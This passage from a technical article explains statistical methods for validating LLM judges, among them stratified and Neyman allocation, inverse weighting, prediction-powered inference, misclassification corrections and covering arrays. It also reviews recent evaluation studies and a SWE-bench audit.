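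Correcting for dependence afterwards is hard if the sample has very few groups. When Qiu resampled whole projects instead of single tasks, the 95% intervals contained the truth 53% of the time with two projects and never with one. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals based on standard errors adjusted for groups also contained the truth too rarely in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that included the groups achieved the right coverage, but it had an advantage because the data came from the same kind of model.

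A further complication is that groups of combinations overlap. A text that combines metaphor, red herring and modus ponens shares a skill with every other text that uses any of the three. With 20 tools and k = 3, about 40% of all pairs of combinations share at least one tool. If a judge misreads calendar entries, it may err on every combination that includes the calendar.

A simple random sample of combinations still works despite this overlap when the target is the average over all 1,140 sets of three. The sample contains calendar combinations in about the same proportion as the full list, and the ordinary interval is valid. But if the goal is to generalise to tools outside the original 20, and the judge's errors depend mostly on the tool, the effective sample size may be closer to 20 than to the number of labelled cases.

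An evaluator can avoid repeated evidence by labelling one case per combination. Labelling a few more is sometimes worthwhile, because understanding the combination takes most of the labeller's time. Suppose understanding a combination takes 40 minutes and labelling each output takes another 10. If the correlation between cases from the same combination is 0.5, the standard formula for the best number of cases per combination gives √((40/10) × (1 − 0.5)/0.5) = 2. For the same total labour, labelling one case per combination gives 11% more variance than labelling two, and labelling nine gives 60% more.

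### Stratified sampling and the cost of labels

Evaluators can also use known differences between groups to improve precision. Qiu sampled from MATH-500, a set of maths problems in 35 categories of subject and difficulty. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score 58% of the time when each sample's problems all came from 12 of the categories, and 99% of the time when every sample had the same mix of categories. With a fixed mix, differences between the categories no longer added random error, because no sample could have too many problems from the hard ones.

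In *stratified sampling*, the evaluator divides the cases into groups, called strata, draws a random sample from each, and weights each stratum's error rate by its share of all cases. The strata can be based on the value of k, the judge's verdict, or anything else the evaluator knows before labelling.

The strata don't have to get labels in proportion to their size. For a given total cost, the most precise estimate of the average comes from *optimal allocation*:

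n_h ∝ N_h σ_h / √c_h

Here n_h is the number of labels in stratum h, N_h is its number of cases, c_h is the cost of one label, and σ_h is the standard deviation of the quantity being measured. For a judge that is wrong on a share p of the stratum's cases, σ_h = √(p(1 − p)), which is largest at p = 50%, where it is hardest to guess whether the judge is right. Strata therefore get more labels if they are large or have p close to 50%, and fewer if their labels are expensive. When labels cost the same in every stratum, this is called Neyman allocation.

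Suppose a second judge scores every case and agrees with the first on 90% of them. The first judge is wrong on 2% of the cases where they agree and on 40% of those where they disagree, so its overall error rate is 5.8%. The table shows what 300 labels can achieve if all labels cost the same.

| How the evaluator allocates 300 labels | Labels where judges agree | Labels where judges disagree | Standard error (points) | Random labels needed to match |
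|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 270 | about 30 | 1.35 | 300 |
| Strata in proportion to size | 270 | 30 | 1.18 | 394 |
| Optimal allocation | 216 | 84 | 1.01 | 535 |
| Mostly disagreements | 30 | 270 | 2.32 | 102 |

Optimal allocation gives the disagreements 28% of the labels although they are 10% of the cases. A simple random sample would need about 535 labels for the same precision.

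The last row shows what happens when an evaluator labels too few cases where the two judges agree. Nearly a third of the judge's errors are on these cases, but the error rate among them is only 2%, and 30 labels are too few to measure it. More than half the time, the 30 labeled cases contain no errors, and the overall estimate then comes out near 4% instead of 5.8%.

The best allocation also depends on how much each label costs. Disagreements are probably harder for people to judge too, so suppose each one costs four times as much to label as an agreed case. A budget that would buy 300 labels on agreed cases is then best spent on about 168 agreed cases and 33 disagreements, which gives a standard error of 1.29 points. Keeping the earlier ratio of 216 to 84 on the same budget would raise the standard error to 1.37 points, so ignoring costs makes little difference in this example.

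The evaluator doesn't know the 2% and the 40% in advance, but can estimate them with a pilot or use a substitute that needs no labels. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller model to estimate where a larger model's results will be hard to predict. The smaller model answers each question ten times. The method then groups the questions by how much those answers vary, and gives more labels to the groups with less agreement.

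They used this signal cautiously, adding 0.75 to a variability estimate that can't exceed 0.5. This meant no group could be sampled at more than 1.67 times the rate of another, whereas the optimal ratio in the example with two judges is 3.5. Even so, the method needed on average 22.9% fewer labels than random sampling for the same precision. However, it was estimating the larger model's scores on questions with known answers, and the saving could differ for a judge's error rate.

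Label savings can also be much smaller. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies how to allocate labels when an evaluator wants a separate estimate for each of many tasks and doesn't know which are difficult. The method re-estimates each task's variance after every label and uses the result to choose which task to label next. Compared with equal allocation, it saved up to 22.7% of labels in simulations but only up to 4.5% on a real survey with 68 questions.

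The gain was probably small because the best number of labels for a group grows only with the square root of its variance. The variances in the survey differed tenfold, from 0.024 to 0.239, so among groups of equal size, the most variable would need only about three times as many labels as the least variable. Judging from the reported spread of the variances, knowing them exactly would have saved only about a tenth of the labels. An evaluator with a few hundred labels and no strong clue about where errors occur loses little by allocating labels in proportion to group size.

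The best allocation also depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. If the evaluator wants a separate error rate for each k from 2 to 6, labeling an equal number of cases for each k is a sensible start, even if most cases have k = 2. But 200 labels then provide only 40 for each k, and finding no errors in 40 cases only rules out error rates above about 7%.

### Unequal chances of selection

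Stratified sampling gives cases different chances of selection, and the analysis must correct for this. *Inverse weighting* does so by weighting each labelled case by one divided by its probability of selection, so a case with a 10% chance counts as ten cases. Without the weights, a sample can give a badly misleading estimate of how often the judge is wrong.

Broadwater and Broadwater's validation sample may be an example. One of them labelled 200 responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the labels matched the verdicts on 80.0% of them. The published percentages imply that the judge marked 90 responses as failures, 73 of them correctly, and passed 110, including 23 real failures. The judge therefore caught 73 of the 96 real failures, or 76%.

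But 90 of 200 is 45%, whereas in the main experiment the judge marked only 7.5% of Qwen's responses and 0.63% of Gemma 3n E4B's as failures. The validation sample must therefore have contained a far higher share of failures than a random one would. At the 7.5% rate, the judge marks 75 of every 1,000 Qwen responses as failures and passes 925. If the validation responses were chosen at random within each verdict and the judge is equally reliable on both models, about 61 of those 75 are real failures, as are about 193 of the 925. The judge would then catch only 61 of 254 real failures, or 24%. The agreement rate would hardly change, at 79%, so it would not reveal the problem.

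Weights can also make an estimate unstable. A case with a 0.1% chance of selection represents 1,000 cases, so if the full list has 10,000, an error on that case adds ten percentage points to the estimated error rate. Liu and colleagues tried two versions of an earlier method that gives each question its own weight, and neither did better than random sampling on any of their four benchmarks. They attribute this to questions that the smaller model found easy and the larger model found hard, which had a low chance of selection and therefore a very large weight, so they used a few strata instead.

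Choosing some of the cases to label completely at random is a simple way to limit how much any one label can affect the estimate. If 60 of 300 labels go to cases drawn at random from a list of 10,000, every case has at least a 0.6% chance of selection. Each labeled case then represents at most about 167 cases on the list, so a single error can add no more than 1.7 percentage points to the estimated error rate.

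*Adaptive selection* uses the labels collected so far to choose the next case. It can find the difficult areas without a separate pilot, but it can go wrong when the early labels are unrepresentative. If the first ten cases in a stratum happen to contain no errors, a naive rule estimates its variance as zero and stops sampling there, so the estimate is never corrected. Ye and colleagues avoid this by using a high but plausible value for each variance rather than the best guess, so a task with few labels can still be selected.

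The evaluator must also record each case's chance of selection at the time of the draw. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) studies platforms where people compare answers from two models and earlier results influence which pair comes next. Pairs that appear often have more influence on the ranking. If the platform's model of people's preferences is wrong, ignoring these unequal chances can produce a different ranking from the intended one, however many comparisons the platform collects.

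Sargent and colleagues correct this with inverse weights and use an automated judge's scores on cases without human labels to make the estimates more precise. They prove that when the judge is imperfect, the platform must keep sampling some cases at random for its estimates to be valid. It needs less random sampling when the judge is better.

Evaluators who select cases adaptively may also be tempted to stop as soon as the result looks good. If they recalculate an ordinary 95% interval after every label and stop the first time the whole interval is below a target error rate, the chance of wrongly declaring success can be well above 5%. Fixing the number of labels in advance avoids this.

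### What happens when only suspicious cases are checked

Checking the most suspicious cases is a good way to find errors, but the error rate among them overstates the overall rate. Broadwater and Broadwater trained a model to predict which of the 4,923 apparently safe prompts would fail with more attempts. Among the tenth of prompts that it ranked as riskiest, 40.8% failed, compared with 16.0% overall. Using 40.8% as the rate for all the prompts would overestimate it by a factor of 2.5. Checking only that tenth would also miss three quarters of the hidden failures.

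OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified had a similar design. The benchmark has 500 coding problems, and the company's model o3 did not consistently solve 138 of them in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each of the 138, and another team checked every issue they flagged. The reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 problems (59.4%).

That percentage describes problems that o3 often failed, which are the most likely to have tests that reject correct solutions. For the whole benchmark, the audit shows only that at least 82 of 500 problems (16%) are flawed, assuming the reviewers were right. The 362 unaudited problems could all be sound or all be flawed, so the true share could be anywhere from 16% to 89%, though 89% is implausible.

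The selection also favoured flaws that make correct solutions fail. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need, such as a particular function name. In another 18.8%, they checked for features that weren't in the problem description. Problems with tests that are too weak would tend to be among the 362 that nobody audited, because models pass them.

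A model can pass even tests that reject correct code, because it may have memorized the original solution in training. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had identified as almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the problem didn't clearly ask for, and the model's reasoning showed that it had memorized the parameter from the software's release notes. If the auditors had chosen only problems that GPT-5.2 failed, they might have missed many of these.

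Reviewing a random sample of the remaining 362 problems would have removed much of the uncertainty. If the engineers had reviewed 100 of them and found five flawed, the estimate for the whole benchmark would be about 20%, with an interval of roughly 18% to 24%. This would have taken 72% more reviews and narrowed the range from 73 percentage points to about six.

### How recent audits of agent skills chose their cases

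Agent skills are files of instructions, sometimes with programs attached, that teach an AI agent how to do a kind of task. Two recent studies used language models to label thousands of items about such skills and checked a sample by hand.

Tan, Huang and Sun (2026), in *Skill Coverage*, extracted individual rules from skill files, such as using Excel formulas for calculated values in a spreadsheet. DeepSeek V4 Flash then judged whether an agent's run had tested each rule and, if so, whether the agent had followed it. Two people independently labelled a sample of 359 of the 5,298 pairs of a rule and a run. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*, studied how developers modify published skills. They used a language model to label 1,220 sets of changes and drew a random sample of 293.

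Both sample sizes match the textbook calculation for estimating a percentage to within five points with 95% confidence. This takes at most about 384 cases, the number needed when the true value is 50%. Shorter lists need fewer, with 359 for a list of 5,298 and 293 for one of 1,220. A five-point margin is reasonable for a figure near 50%, but wide for a judge whose error rate might be 3%. It also applies only to a single percentage for the whole list. Tan and colleagues studied 202 skill files, so their sample has fewer than two cases per file on average.

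The two human labellers agreed on whether a run had tested a rule in 352 of the 359 cases. The judge matched the human labels in 318. Its error rate is about 11%, with an interval of 8.5% to 15.1%, assuming the human labels are right and every pair had the same chance of being selected.

The larger uncertainty comes from the choice of runs. All 359 cases came from one agent, Codex running GPT-5.5, which had the highest success rate. Tan and colleagues then applied the judge to five agents, two of which ran DeepSeek models, one of them the same model as the judge. The share of rules that an agent's runs tested ranged from 38.7% to 45.5%. The judge had an 11% error rate on Codex, and if it makes different mistakes on the other agents, those differences could easily produce part of the seven-point spread.

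Spreading the 359 labels across all five agents would have covered the cases the study was about without requiring more labels. However, each agent would have had only about 72 labeled cases, too few to measure the judge's error rate precisely for that agent. With 8 errors in 72 cases, for example, the interval for the error rate would be 6% to 20%.

Wu and colleagues checked their random sample of 293 records and all 35 records for which the language model had reported low confidence in at least one label. Ten records were in both groups, so they checked 318 in total. This is a good design because it covers every low-confidence record and still includes a random sample of the rest.

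Their reported agreement, though, pools all 318 records, which come from two groups with different chances of selection. Low-confidence records make up 11% of the sample but only 3% of the full list. If the model was wrong on 40% of low-confidence records and 10% of the others, the sample would show an error rate of 13.3%, when the true rate would be 10.9%. The actual effect may be smaller. Counting each low-confidence record once and each of the other 283 about 4.2 times would correct for the difference in selection.

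Results for individual categories need far more labels than an overall figure. Broadwater and Broadwater checked a sample of similar size, 200 responses, though it came from a safety test rather than an audit of skills. The judge and the human agreed on 80.0% of the responses, with an interval of 74% to 85%. The judge labeled only 12 responses "harmful", and the human agreed that all 12 were failures, but that result is still compatible with a true rate as low as 76%. Of ten responses that the judge called gibberish, the human considered six acceptable, and the interval around that 60% runs from 31% to 83%. Broadwater and Broadwater warn that most categories have too few examples for reliable estimates.

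Stratifying the sample by the judge's label would produce those estimates efficiently. If people labeled about 100 responses from each of the judge's five categories, 500 in all, the sample would estimate each category's rate to within roughly ten percentage points. A simple random sample of 500 Qwen responses would probably contain fewer than 40 that the judge had marked as failures of any kind.

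## How does a measured error rate correct a capability score?

Evaluators can use a validation sample to estimate how often a judge is wrong and to turn the judge's pass rate into an estimate of the model's true success rate. Even an accurate judge can need this correction. A judge that agrees with the truth on 95% of outputs can score one model up to five points too high and another up to five points too low. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, point out that such a judge can reliably rank two models only if their true scores differ by more than ten points.

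The *misclassification correction* works backwards from the judge's sensitivity and specificity. Let θ be the true success rate, p the judge's pass rate, q1 its sensitivity and q0 its specificity. The judge passes a share q1 of the true successes and a share 1 − q0 of the true failures, so

p = θq1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

The judge from the earlier example has 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity, and it passes 48% of a model's outputs. The formula corrects this score to 0.28/0.70, or 40%, which is the true success rate. The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges. They also show that the raw score is too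 high when the true success rate is below (1 − q0)/(2 − q0 − q1) and too low when it is above, where q0 is specificity and q1 is sensitivity. For this judge, that threshold is 67%.

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI), which doesn't need either rate, subtracts the judge's average error in the validation sample from the pass rate. If the judge wrongly passes 24 of 200 labelled outputs and wrongly fails 8, it overstates the success rate by 16/200, or 8 percentage points, so a pass rate of 48% is corrected to 48 − 8 = 40%.

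The name dates from 2023, but survey statisticians have long used the same idea, which they call the *difference estimator*. A forester might estimate the volume of every tree in a wood by eye and then carefully measure thirty of them. If the eye estimates for those thirty are too high by 0.1 cubic metres on average, the forester subtracts 0.1 from the average for the whole wood. The judge's verdicts correspond to the eye estimates, and the reference labels correspond to the careful measurements.

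Both methods move the score towards what the reference labels would have given, so the corrected score is only as accurate as those labels. In the RITE study, PPI would add 20 points to the judge's score, but much of that increase would be wrong if the human labellers were too lenient.

### One formula for all the corrections

The two methods agree when the validation sample has the same share of passed outputs as the full list, which rarely happens in practice. Suppose the judge passes 48% of all 100,000 outputs, but 52% of the validation sample, or 104 of 200. Of those 104, 78 are true successes, as are 8 of the 96 that the judge fails. The true success rate in the sample is 86/200, or 43%. This is probably a little high, because the sample has too many passed outputs.

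Every method adjusts the 43% for this imbalance, and the only difference is by how much:

estimate = y + λ(p − p_v)

Here y is the true success rate in the validation sample, p_v is the judge's pass rate in that sample, and λ sets the size of the adjustment. With λ = 0, the evaluator uses only the validation labels. PPI sets λ = 1. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the misclassification correction is equivalent to setting λ = 1/(q0 + q1 − 1).

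The *tuned* form of PPI, often called PPI++, chooses the λ that makes the estimate most precise. With a very long list of judged outputs, the best λ is the true success rate among passed outputs minus the rate among failed ones. In this sample, that is 0.75 − 0.08 = 0.67. This makes sense because replacing a passed output with a failed one lowers the expected number of successes by 0.67, not by 1.

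| Method | λ in this sample | Estimate | Standard error (points) | Labels needed for the same precision without a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels alone | 0 | 43.0% | 3.5 | 200 |
| PPI | 1 | 39.0% | 2.8 | about 310 |
| Tuned PPI | 0.67 | 40.3% | 2.5 | about 380 |
| Misclassification correction | 1.47 | 37.1% | 3.7 | about 180 |

The standard errors are typical for 200 random labels and a true success rate of 40%. The misclassification correction is less precise than ignoring the judge.

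To see why, write r for an output's reference label and v for the judge's verdict, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. With n labels and a very long list,

variance = [var(r) − 2λ cov(r, v) + λ² var(v)] / n

The variance is smallest when λ = cov(r, v)/var(v). It is then 1 − ρ² times the variance from labels alone, where ρ is the correlation between verdicts and labels. Setting λ = 1/(q0 + q1 − 1) instead gives (1 − ρ²)/ρ² times the variance from labels alone. This is an increase whenever ρ² is below a half, as in the example, where ρ² is 0.47.

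*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that in large samples PPI has a lower variance than the misclassification correction unless the judge is perfect. It also proves that, for pass-or-fail labels, no standard method has a lower variance than the tuned form of PPI, provided the validation cases are a random sample and the evaluator knows nothing else about each case.

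Tuning matters most when the judge is poor. If a judge has 60% sensitivity and specificity and half the outputs succeed, the untuned PPI estimate has 60% more variance than an estimate from the labels alone. Tuning would set λ to 0.2 and make the variance slightly lower than with the labels alone. But evaluators have to estimate λ from the same labels, which adds error when there are very few labels.

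### Why the misclassification correction becomes unstable

The denominator q0 + q1 − 1 is called *Youden's J*. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that passes successes and failures at the same rate. A judge that passes 60% of both passes 60% of any set of outputs, so its pass rate contains no information about θ and the formula divides by zero.

When J (sensitivity plus specificity minus 1) is close to zero, the formula magnifies small errors. At a J of 0.2, a one-point error in the pass rate becomes a five-point error in the corrected score. The evaluator also has to estimate J, and a slightly low estimate can push the corrected score outside the range from 0 to 100%. In simulations by Chen and colleagues with 60% sensitivity and specificity, intervals from the misclassification correction were about ten times as wide as those from tuned prediction-powered inference (PPI).

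They then tried the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and pick a winner. They used three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with another model, each with 414 to 494 votes, and treated a random tenth of the votes as the validation sample. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 acted as judges. Both did badly, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

Over 1,000 random splits, the 90% intervals from the misclassification correction were between 76 and 96 points wide, almost the whole possible range. The intervals from untuned PPI were 35 to 44 points wide. Those from tuned PPI were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true win rate about as often as they should. Intervals based on the raw verdicts never contained the true win rate in three of the six combinations of judge and pairing.

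This makes tuned PPI the best of the corrections, but it doesn't show that the judges were worth using. With only the 41 to 49 labels, an ordinary 90% interval would be about 24 to 26 points wide. The published sensitivities and specificities imply a ρ² between about 0.02 and 0.22, so these judges could have reduced the number of labels needed by at most about a fifth.

### When the labels come from another model

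The misclassification correction has one advantage over PPI, which is that it still works when the model's success rate changes, as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity don't. Suppose the evaluator labelled outputs when the model succeeded 40% of the time, and a new version succeeds 80% of the time. The judge now passes 76% of outputs, which understates the score by 4 points. PPI with the old labels still subtracts the 8 points by which the judge overstated the old score, and gives 68%. Tuned PPI gives 59%, because it pulls the estimate towards the old success rate. The misclassification correction gives the correct 80%.

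Lee and colleagues prefer it for this reason. PPI needs labels from the outputs being scored, while the misclassification correction only needs the judge's two error rates to stay the same. The labelled outputs can also contain any mix of successes and failures. In its standard approximation, the variance of the corrected score is

variance = [p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)²q0(1 − q0)/m0 + θ²q1(1 − q1)/m1] / (q0 + q1 − 1)²

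where N is the number of judged outputs, m0 the number of labelled failures and m1 the number of labelled successes. For the judge with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity and the weaker model, the best mix is two failures for every success. Lee and colleagues suggest a pilot of about ten of each to estimate the best mix.

This is easiest when evaluators know the truth in advance, as in tests they build around a known answer. Otherwise, they can't tell which outputs are failures before labelling them. Selecting outputs to label by the judge's verdict distorts the estimates of sensitivity and specificity unless the evaluators reweight the cases.

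The argument requires that a verdict depend only on whether the output truly succeeds. If a model's style or the number of skills in a task also affects the verdict, the error rates change from one set of outputs to the next. In the Chatbot Arena data, GPT-4o-mini's estimated specificity was 74% for comparisons of Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 44% for comparisons of Claude Opus 4 with Qwen3-235B. The samples were small, but a gap this large suggests that error rates measured on one set of outputs may not apply to another.

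### Pooling across k

This assumption is especially likely to fail in evaluations of combined skills. Suppose the judge's specificity is 95% at every k, but its sensitivity falls from 90% at k = 2 to 77% at k = 5, much as it did for the earlier judge that was right 95% of the time on each skill. If the model truly succeeds on 80% of tasks at k = 2 and 50% at k = 5, the measured success rates would be 73% and 41%.

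An evaluator who corrects both scores with the average sensitivity, 83.5%, divides by 0.785 in each case:

k = 2: (0.73 − 0.05)/0.785 = 87%

k = 5: (0.41 − 0.05)/0.785 = 46%

The correct denominators were 0.85 at k = 2 and 0.72 at k = 5, so the corrected score is too high at k = 2 and too low at k = 5. Between the two, the true score falls by 30 points, the raw score by 32, and the corrected score by 41. The correction therefore makes the model look much worse at combining skills than the raw scores do.

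The other methods go wrong in different ways. The table covers the case where half the validation sample comes from each of the two values of k and the evaluator pools the whole sample.

| | k = 2 | k = 5 | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 80% | 50% | 30 |
| Raw judge | 73% | 41% | 32 |
| Misclassification correction, average sensitivity | 87% | 46% | 41 |
| PPI, average error | 81% | 49% | 32 |
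| Tuned PPI, one λ and one sample | 77% | 53% | 24 |

PPI adds the same 8 points to both scores, so it leaves the raw fall unchanged. Tuned PPI starts from the pooled success rate of 65% and adjusts by only 0.74 of the difference in pass rates, so it understates the fall. All three corrections still give an average of 65% or 66% across the two values of k, close to the true average of 65%. A pooled correction can therefore be accurate enough for an overall score even when it misrepresents the trend.

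The solution is to correct the score at each k with labels from that k, unless there is good evidence that labels from other combinations can stand in for them. Checking whether sensitivity differs takes many labels. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between sensitivities of 90% and 77%, an evaluator needs about 125 true successes at each k, which takes roughly 400 labels in total at these success rates. With fewer labels, a test that finds no significant difference is weak grounds for pooling.

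*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) includes the judge's error rates in a maximum-likelihood estimate of the success rate, which is the value that makes the observed labels and verdicts together most likely. One version divides the outputs into strata and allows the judge's accuracy to differ between them. Values of k are natural strata, but the method still needs some evidence about the judge in each one.

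### Sharing one calibration across models

The same problem arises when evaluators label one model's outputs and use the measured error rates to correct several models' scores, which saves a lot of labelling. In May 2026, Fiedler tested how well this method works.

He compared two small open models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on the mathematics and biology questions in MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with known answers. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B acted as judges. In biology, Gemma 3's true lead was 4.8 points. The table gives the estimates of that lead, with 95% intervals.

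| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead in biology (points) | Mistral Large as judge | Gemma 4 31B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −11.5 (−16.5 to −6.3) |
| Misclassification correction, shared | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −21.8 (−34.1 to −11.7) |
| Misclassification correction, separate for each model | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −6.6 (−64.1 to +34.6) |
| Tuned PPI, separate for each model | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | +13.7 (+4.2 to +22.4) |

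The judges' raw verdicts put the wrong model ahead, and the shared correction made the mistake two to three times as large. This follows directly from the formula. When two models share q0 and q1, subtracting one corrected score from the other leaves

corrected difference = raw difference / J

A shared correction divides the raw difference between two models' scores by J. If J is between 0 and 1, this makes the difference larger but keeps its sign, so the correction adds no evidence about which model is better. Fiedler's estimates of J for Qwen 2.5 were 0.382 with Mistral Large and 0.528 with Gemma 4 31B, and dividing the raw differences by those numbers reproduces the shared corrections almost exactly. For Gemma 3, J was only 0.094 and 0.181. The pooling example works the same way, since 32/0.785 is about 41.

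Dorner and colleagues describe one way that raw verdicts can reverse a ranking. Suppose the questions have two possible answers, the judge's own answers serve as the key, and every tested model is right whenever the judge is right. A model then disagrees with the key only when the judge is wrong and the model is right. A better model is right on more of the questions the judge gets wrong, so it receives a lower score.

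Separate calibration avoided the confident mistake in biology, but the misclassification correction became too imprecise to use. Tuned PPI correctly put Gemma 3 ahead, but estimated its lead at nearly three times the true size. With twice as many labels, tuned PPI's intervals still lay entirely above the true difference. PPI does not systematically overestimate differences when the labels are a random sample. These estimates use the same split of questions into validation and test sets, so an unlucky split may partly explain the error.

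Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models, with intervals. This would have given a clear warning in biology, where the intervals for the difference excluded zero with both judges, but not in mathematics, where they included zero. The two models were almost tied in mathematics, with Gemma 3 ahead by 0.3 points, yet the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded a tie. An interval for the difference in J that includes zero often means only that there were too few labels to detect a difference.

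### How many labels can a judge save?

An evaluator with a judge needs about (1 − ρ²)n labels to match the precision of n labels alone. A correlation of 0.5 saves 25% of the labels, 0.7 saves 49% and 0.9 saves 81%. These are upper limits, no matter how many outputs the judge scores. The actual saving is ρ² × N/(N + n), where N is the number of outputs with a verdict but no label, so the judge saves less when N is small relative to n. With 200 labels and 1,000 other outputs, the judge in the first example saves 39% instead of 47%.

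A high agreement rate doesn't guarantee a high correlation. Suppose a model succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks and the judge agrees with the truth on 90. If the judge catches all ten failures but wrongly rejects ten successes, the squared correlation ρ² is 0.44. If it makes five mistakes of each kind, ρ² is 0.20. If it passes every task, it doesn't reduce the number of labels needed.

Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed a half in cases like these, so a judge can at best halve the number of labels needed. They assume that true scores and verdicts are both pass-or-fail, that the labelled cases are a simple random sample, and that the estimate is unbiased and doesn't use the prompts' content. They also assume that the judge agrees with the truth at least 50% of the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds.

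They present the last condition as a description of the frontier, where the model being tested is better than the judge. This fits tasks that are about as hard to judge as to do, such as answering multiple-choice questions. A judge that passes every output is right exactly as often as the model succeeds, so the condition also means that the actual judge is no more accurate than one that passes everything. By symmetry, the limit also holds when the judge is no more accurate than one that fails everything, which could easily happen at high k, where models fail most tasks.

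The same threshold affects the choice of correction. When ρ² is at most a half, the misclassification correction is at best as precise as the labels alone, so an evaluator who has a random sample of labels for a frontier model gains no precision by using the correction.

The limit is higher for better judges. If the judge makes a fraction ε as many mistakes as the model, labels can be worth up to 2/ε times as much. In the first example, the judge is wrong on 16% of outputs and the model fails on 60%, so the limit is 7.5. The actual gain there is a factor of 1.9, so the limit can be far above the actual gain.

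Dorner and colleagues checked the theory on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and on MT-Bench, where experts compare chatbots' answers. The gain stayed below two, often well below, except when strong judges scored the much weaker Llama 2 7B on MMLU. Using the judge's stated probabilities instead of plain verdicts helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as judge, the gain rose just above two for the slightly weaker Llama 3 70B but stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5. These models are now old, but the proof doesn't depend on which models are involved.

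When the goal is to compare two systems, the number of human labels saved depends on a different correlation. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) shows that the share of labels saved is about the square of the correlation between the difference in human ratings of the two systems' outputs on the same input and the difference in their automatic scores. An automatic score could correlate well with human ratings of a single system because it separates easy inputs from hard ones, but be almost useless for telling two similar systems apart. The paper proposes choosing between automatic scores by averaging the squared correlation over all pairs of systems. An average of 0.4 means about 40% fewer labels.

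### Choosing labels well or correcting afterwards

An evaluator can also use the judge's verdicts before labelling, by stratifying the validation sample. If each stratum gets labels in proportion to its size, the gain largely overlaps with the gain from correction. When a judge gives only pass or fail verdicts, sampling passed and failed outputs in proportion fixes the imbalance that tuned PPI would have corrected, and both methods have the same variance. Correcting the stratified sample does not reduce the variance further, because every output within a stratum has the same verdict.

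Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, measured the overlap for judges that give graded scores. They used three collections of human preferences between AI answers, and a set of 19 question-answering systems for which people had checked whether the cited evidence supported each answer. They hid three quarters of the human labels and measured how far each method's estimate was from the average of all the labels.

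Dividing the outputs into ten strata by score reduced the mean squared error. Without the strata, the error was 1.07 to 1.62 times as high in the preference data and about 1.5 to 3 times as high for most of the question-answering systems. After stratification, the best possible linear correction, calculated from all the human labels, reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%. In the preference data, a correction fitted separately in each stratum from the revealed labels increased the error by 3% to 9%. Without score strata, the same kind of correction reduced it by 5% to 38%.

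An evaluator who can still choose which cases to label should stratify them by the judge's score and take a weighted average of the labels. Correction is more useful when the labels already exist and came from a simple random sample. Using too many strata can make the estimate less accurate. With 100 labels across the four task groups in one dataset, five strata per group gave a more accurate estimate than ten, which left most strata with only two labels.

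Giving some strata more than their proportional share of labels can exceed the factor-of-two limit, because Dorner and colleagues assume that the labelled cases are a simple random sample. In the earlier example, the judge catches all ten failures in 100 outputs and wrongly rejects ten successes. The outputs it passes are all true successes, so in principle every label could go to the 20 it rejected, and each would be as informative as nine labels from a random sample. But the evaluator would need to use some labels to establish that the judge never passes a failure.

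Liu, Zou and colleagues found that relying on a judge's confidence in this way is risky. They gave more labels to the strata where the scores implied more uncertainty. Across the 19 systems, the change in mean squared error ranged from a 50% reduction to a 72% increase. In the worst case, the scores in the top stratum were close to 1, so the rule cut that stratum's labels from 25 to 5, even though people had approved only 77% of its answers.

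More accurate scores for individual systems don't guarantee a better ranking. With 250 labels per system, the confidence-based rule reduced the error for 13 of the 19 systems, but it identified the best system in 97.2% of trials, compared with 99.1% for proportional sampling.

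## What do tested combinations show about untested ones?

Correcting a judge's errors makes the scores more accurate for combinations that evaluators have tested, but they will never test most combinations. To conclude anything about the rest, they need either a random sample or an assumption about what causes failures. Software testers have long assumed that most failures depend on only a few factors, which lets them check a huge number of combinations with very few tests.

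### Covering every pair with eight tests

A *factor* is anything a tester can vary, such as whether an agent has access to a calendar, and a *configuration* is one setting for each factor. *t-way coverage* is the share of all possible combinations of settings, across every group of t factors, that appear in at least one test. A *covering array* is a set of tests with 100% t-way coverage for a chosen t.

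*Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives a small array for four on/off factors. The table shows this array with four tools as the factors.

| Test | Calendar | Inbox | Database | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | on | on |
| 2 | off | off | off | on |
| 3 | off | off | on | off |
| 4 | off | on | off | off |
| 5 | on | off | off | off |

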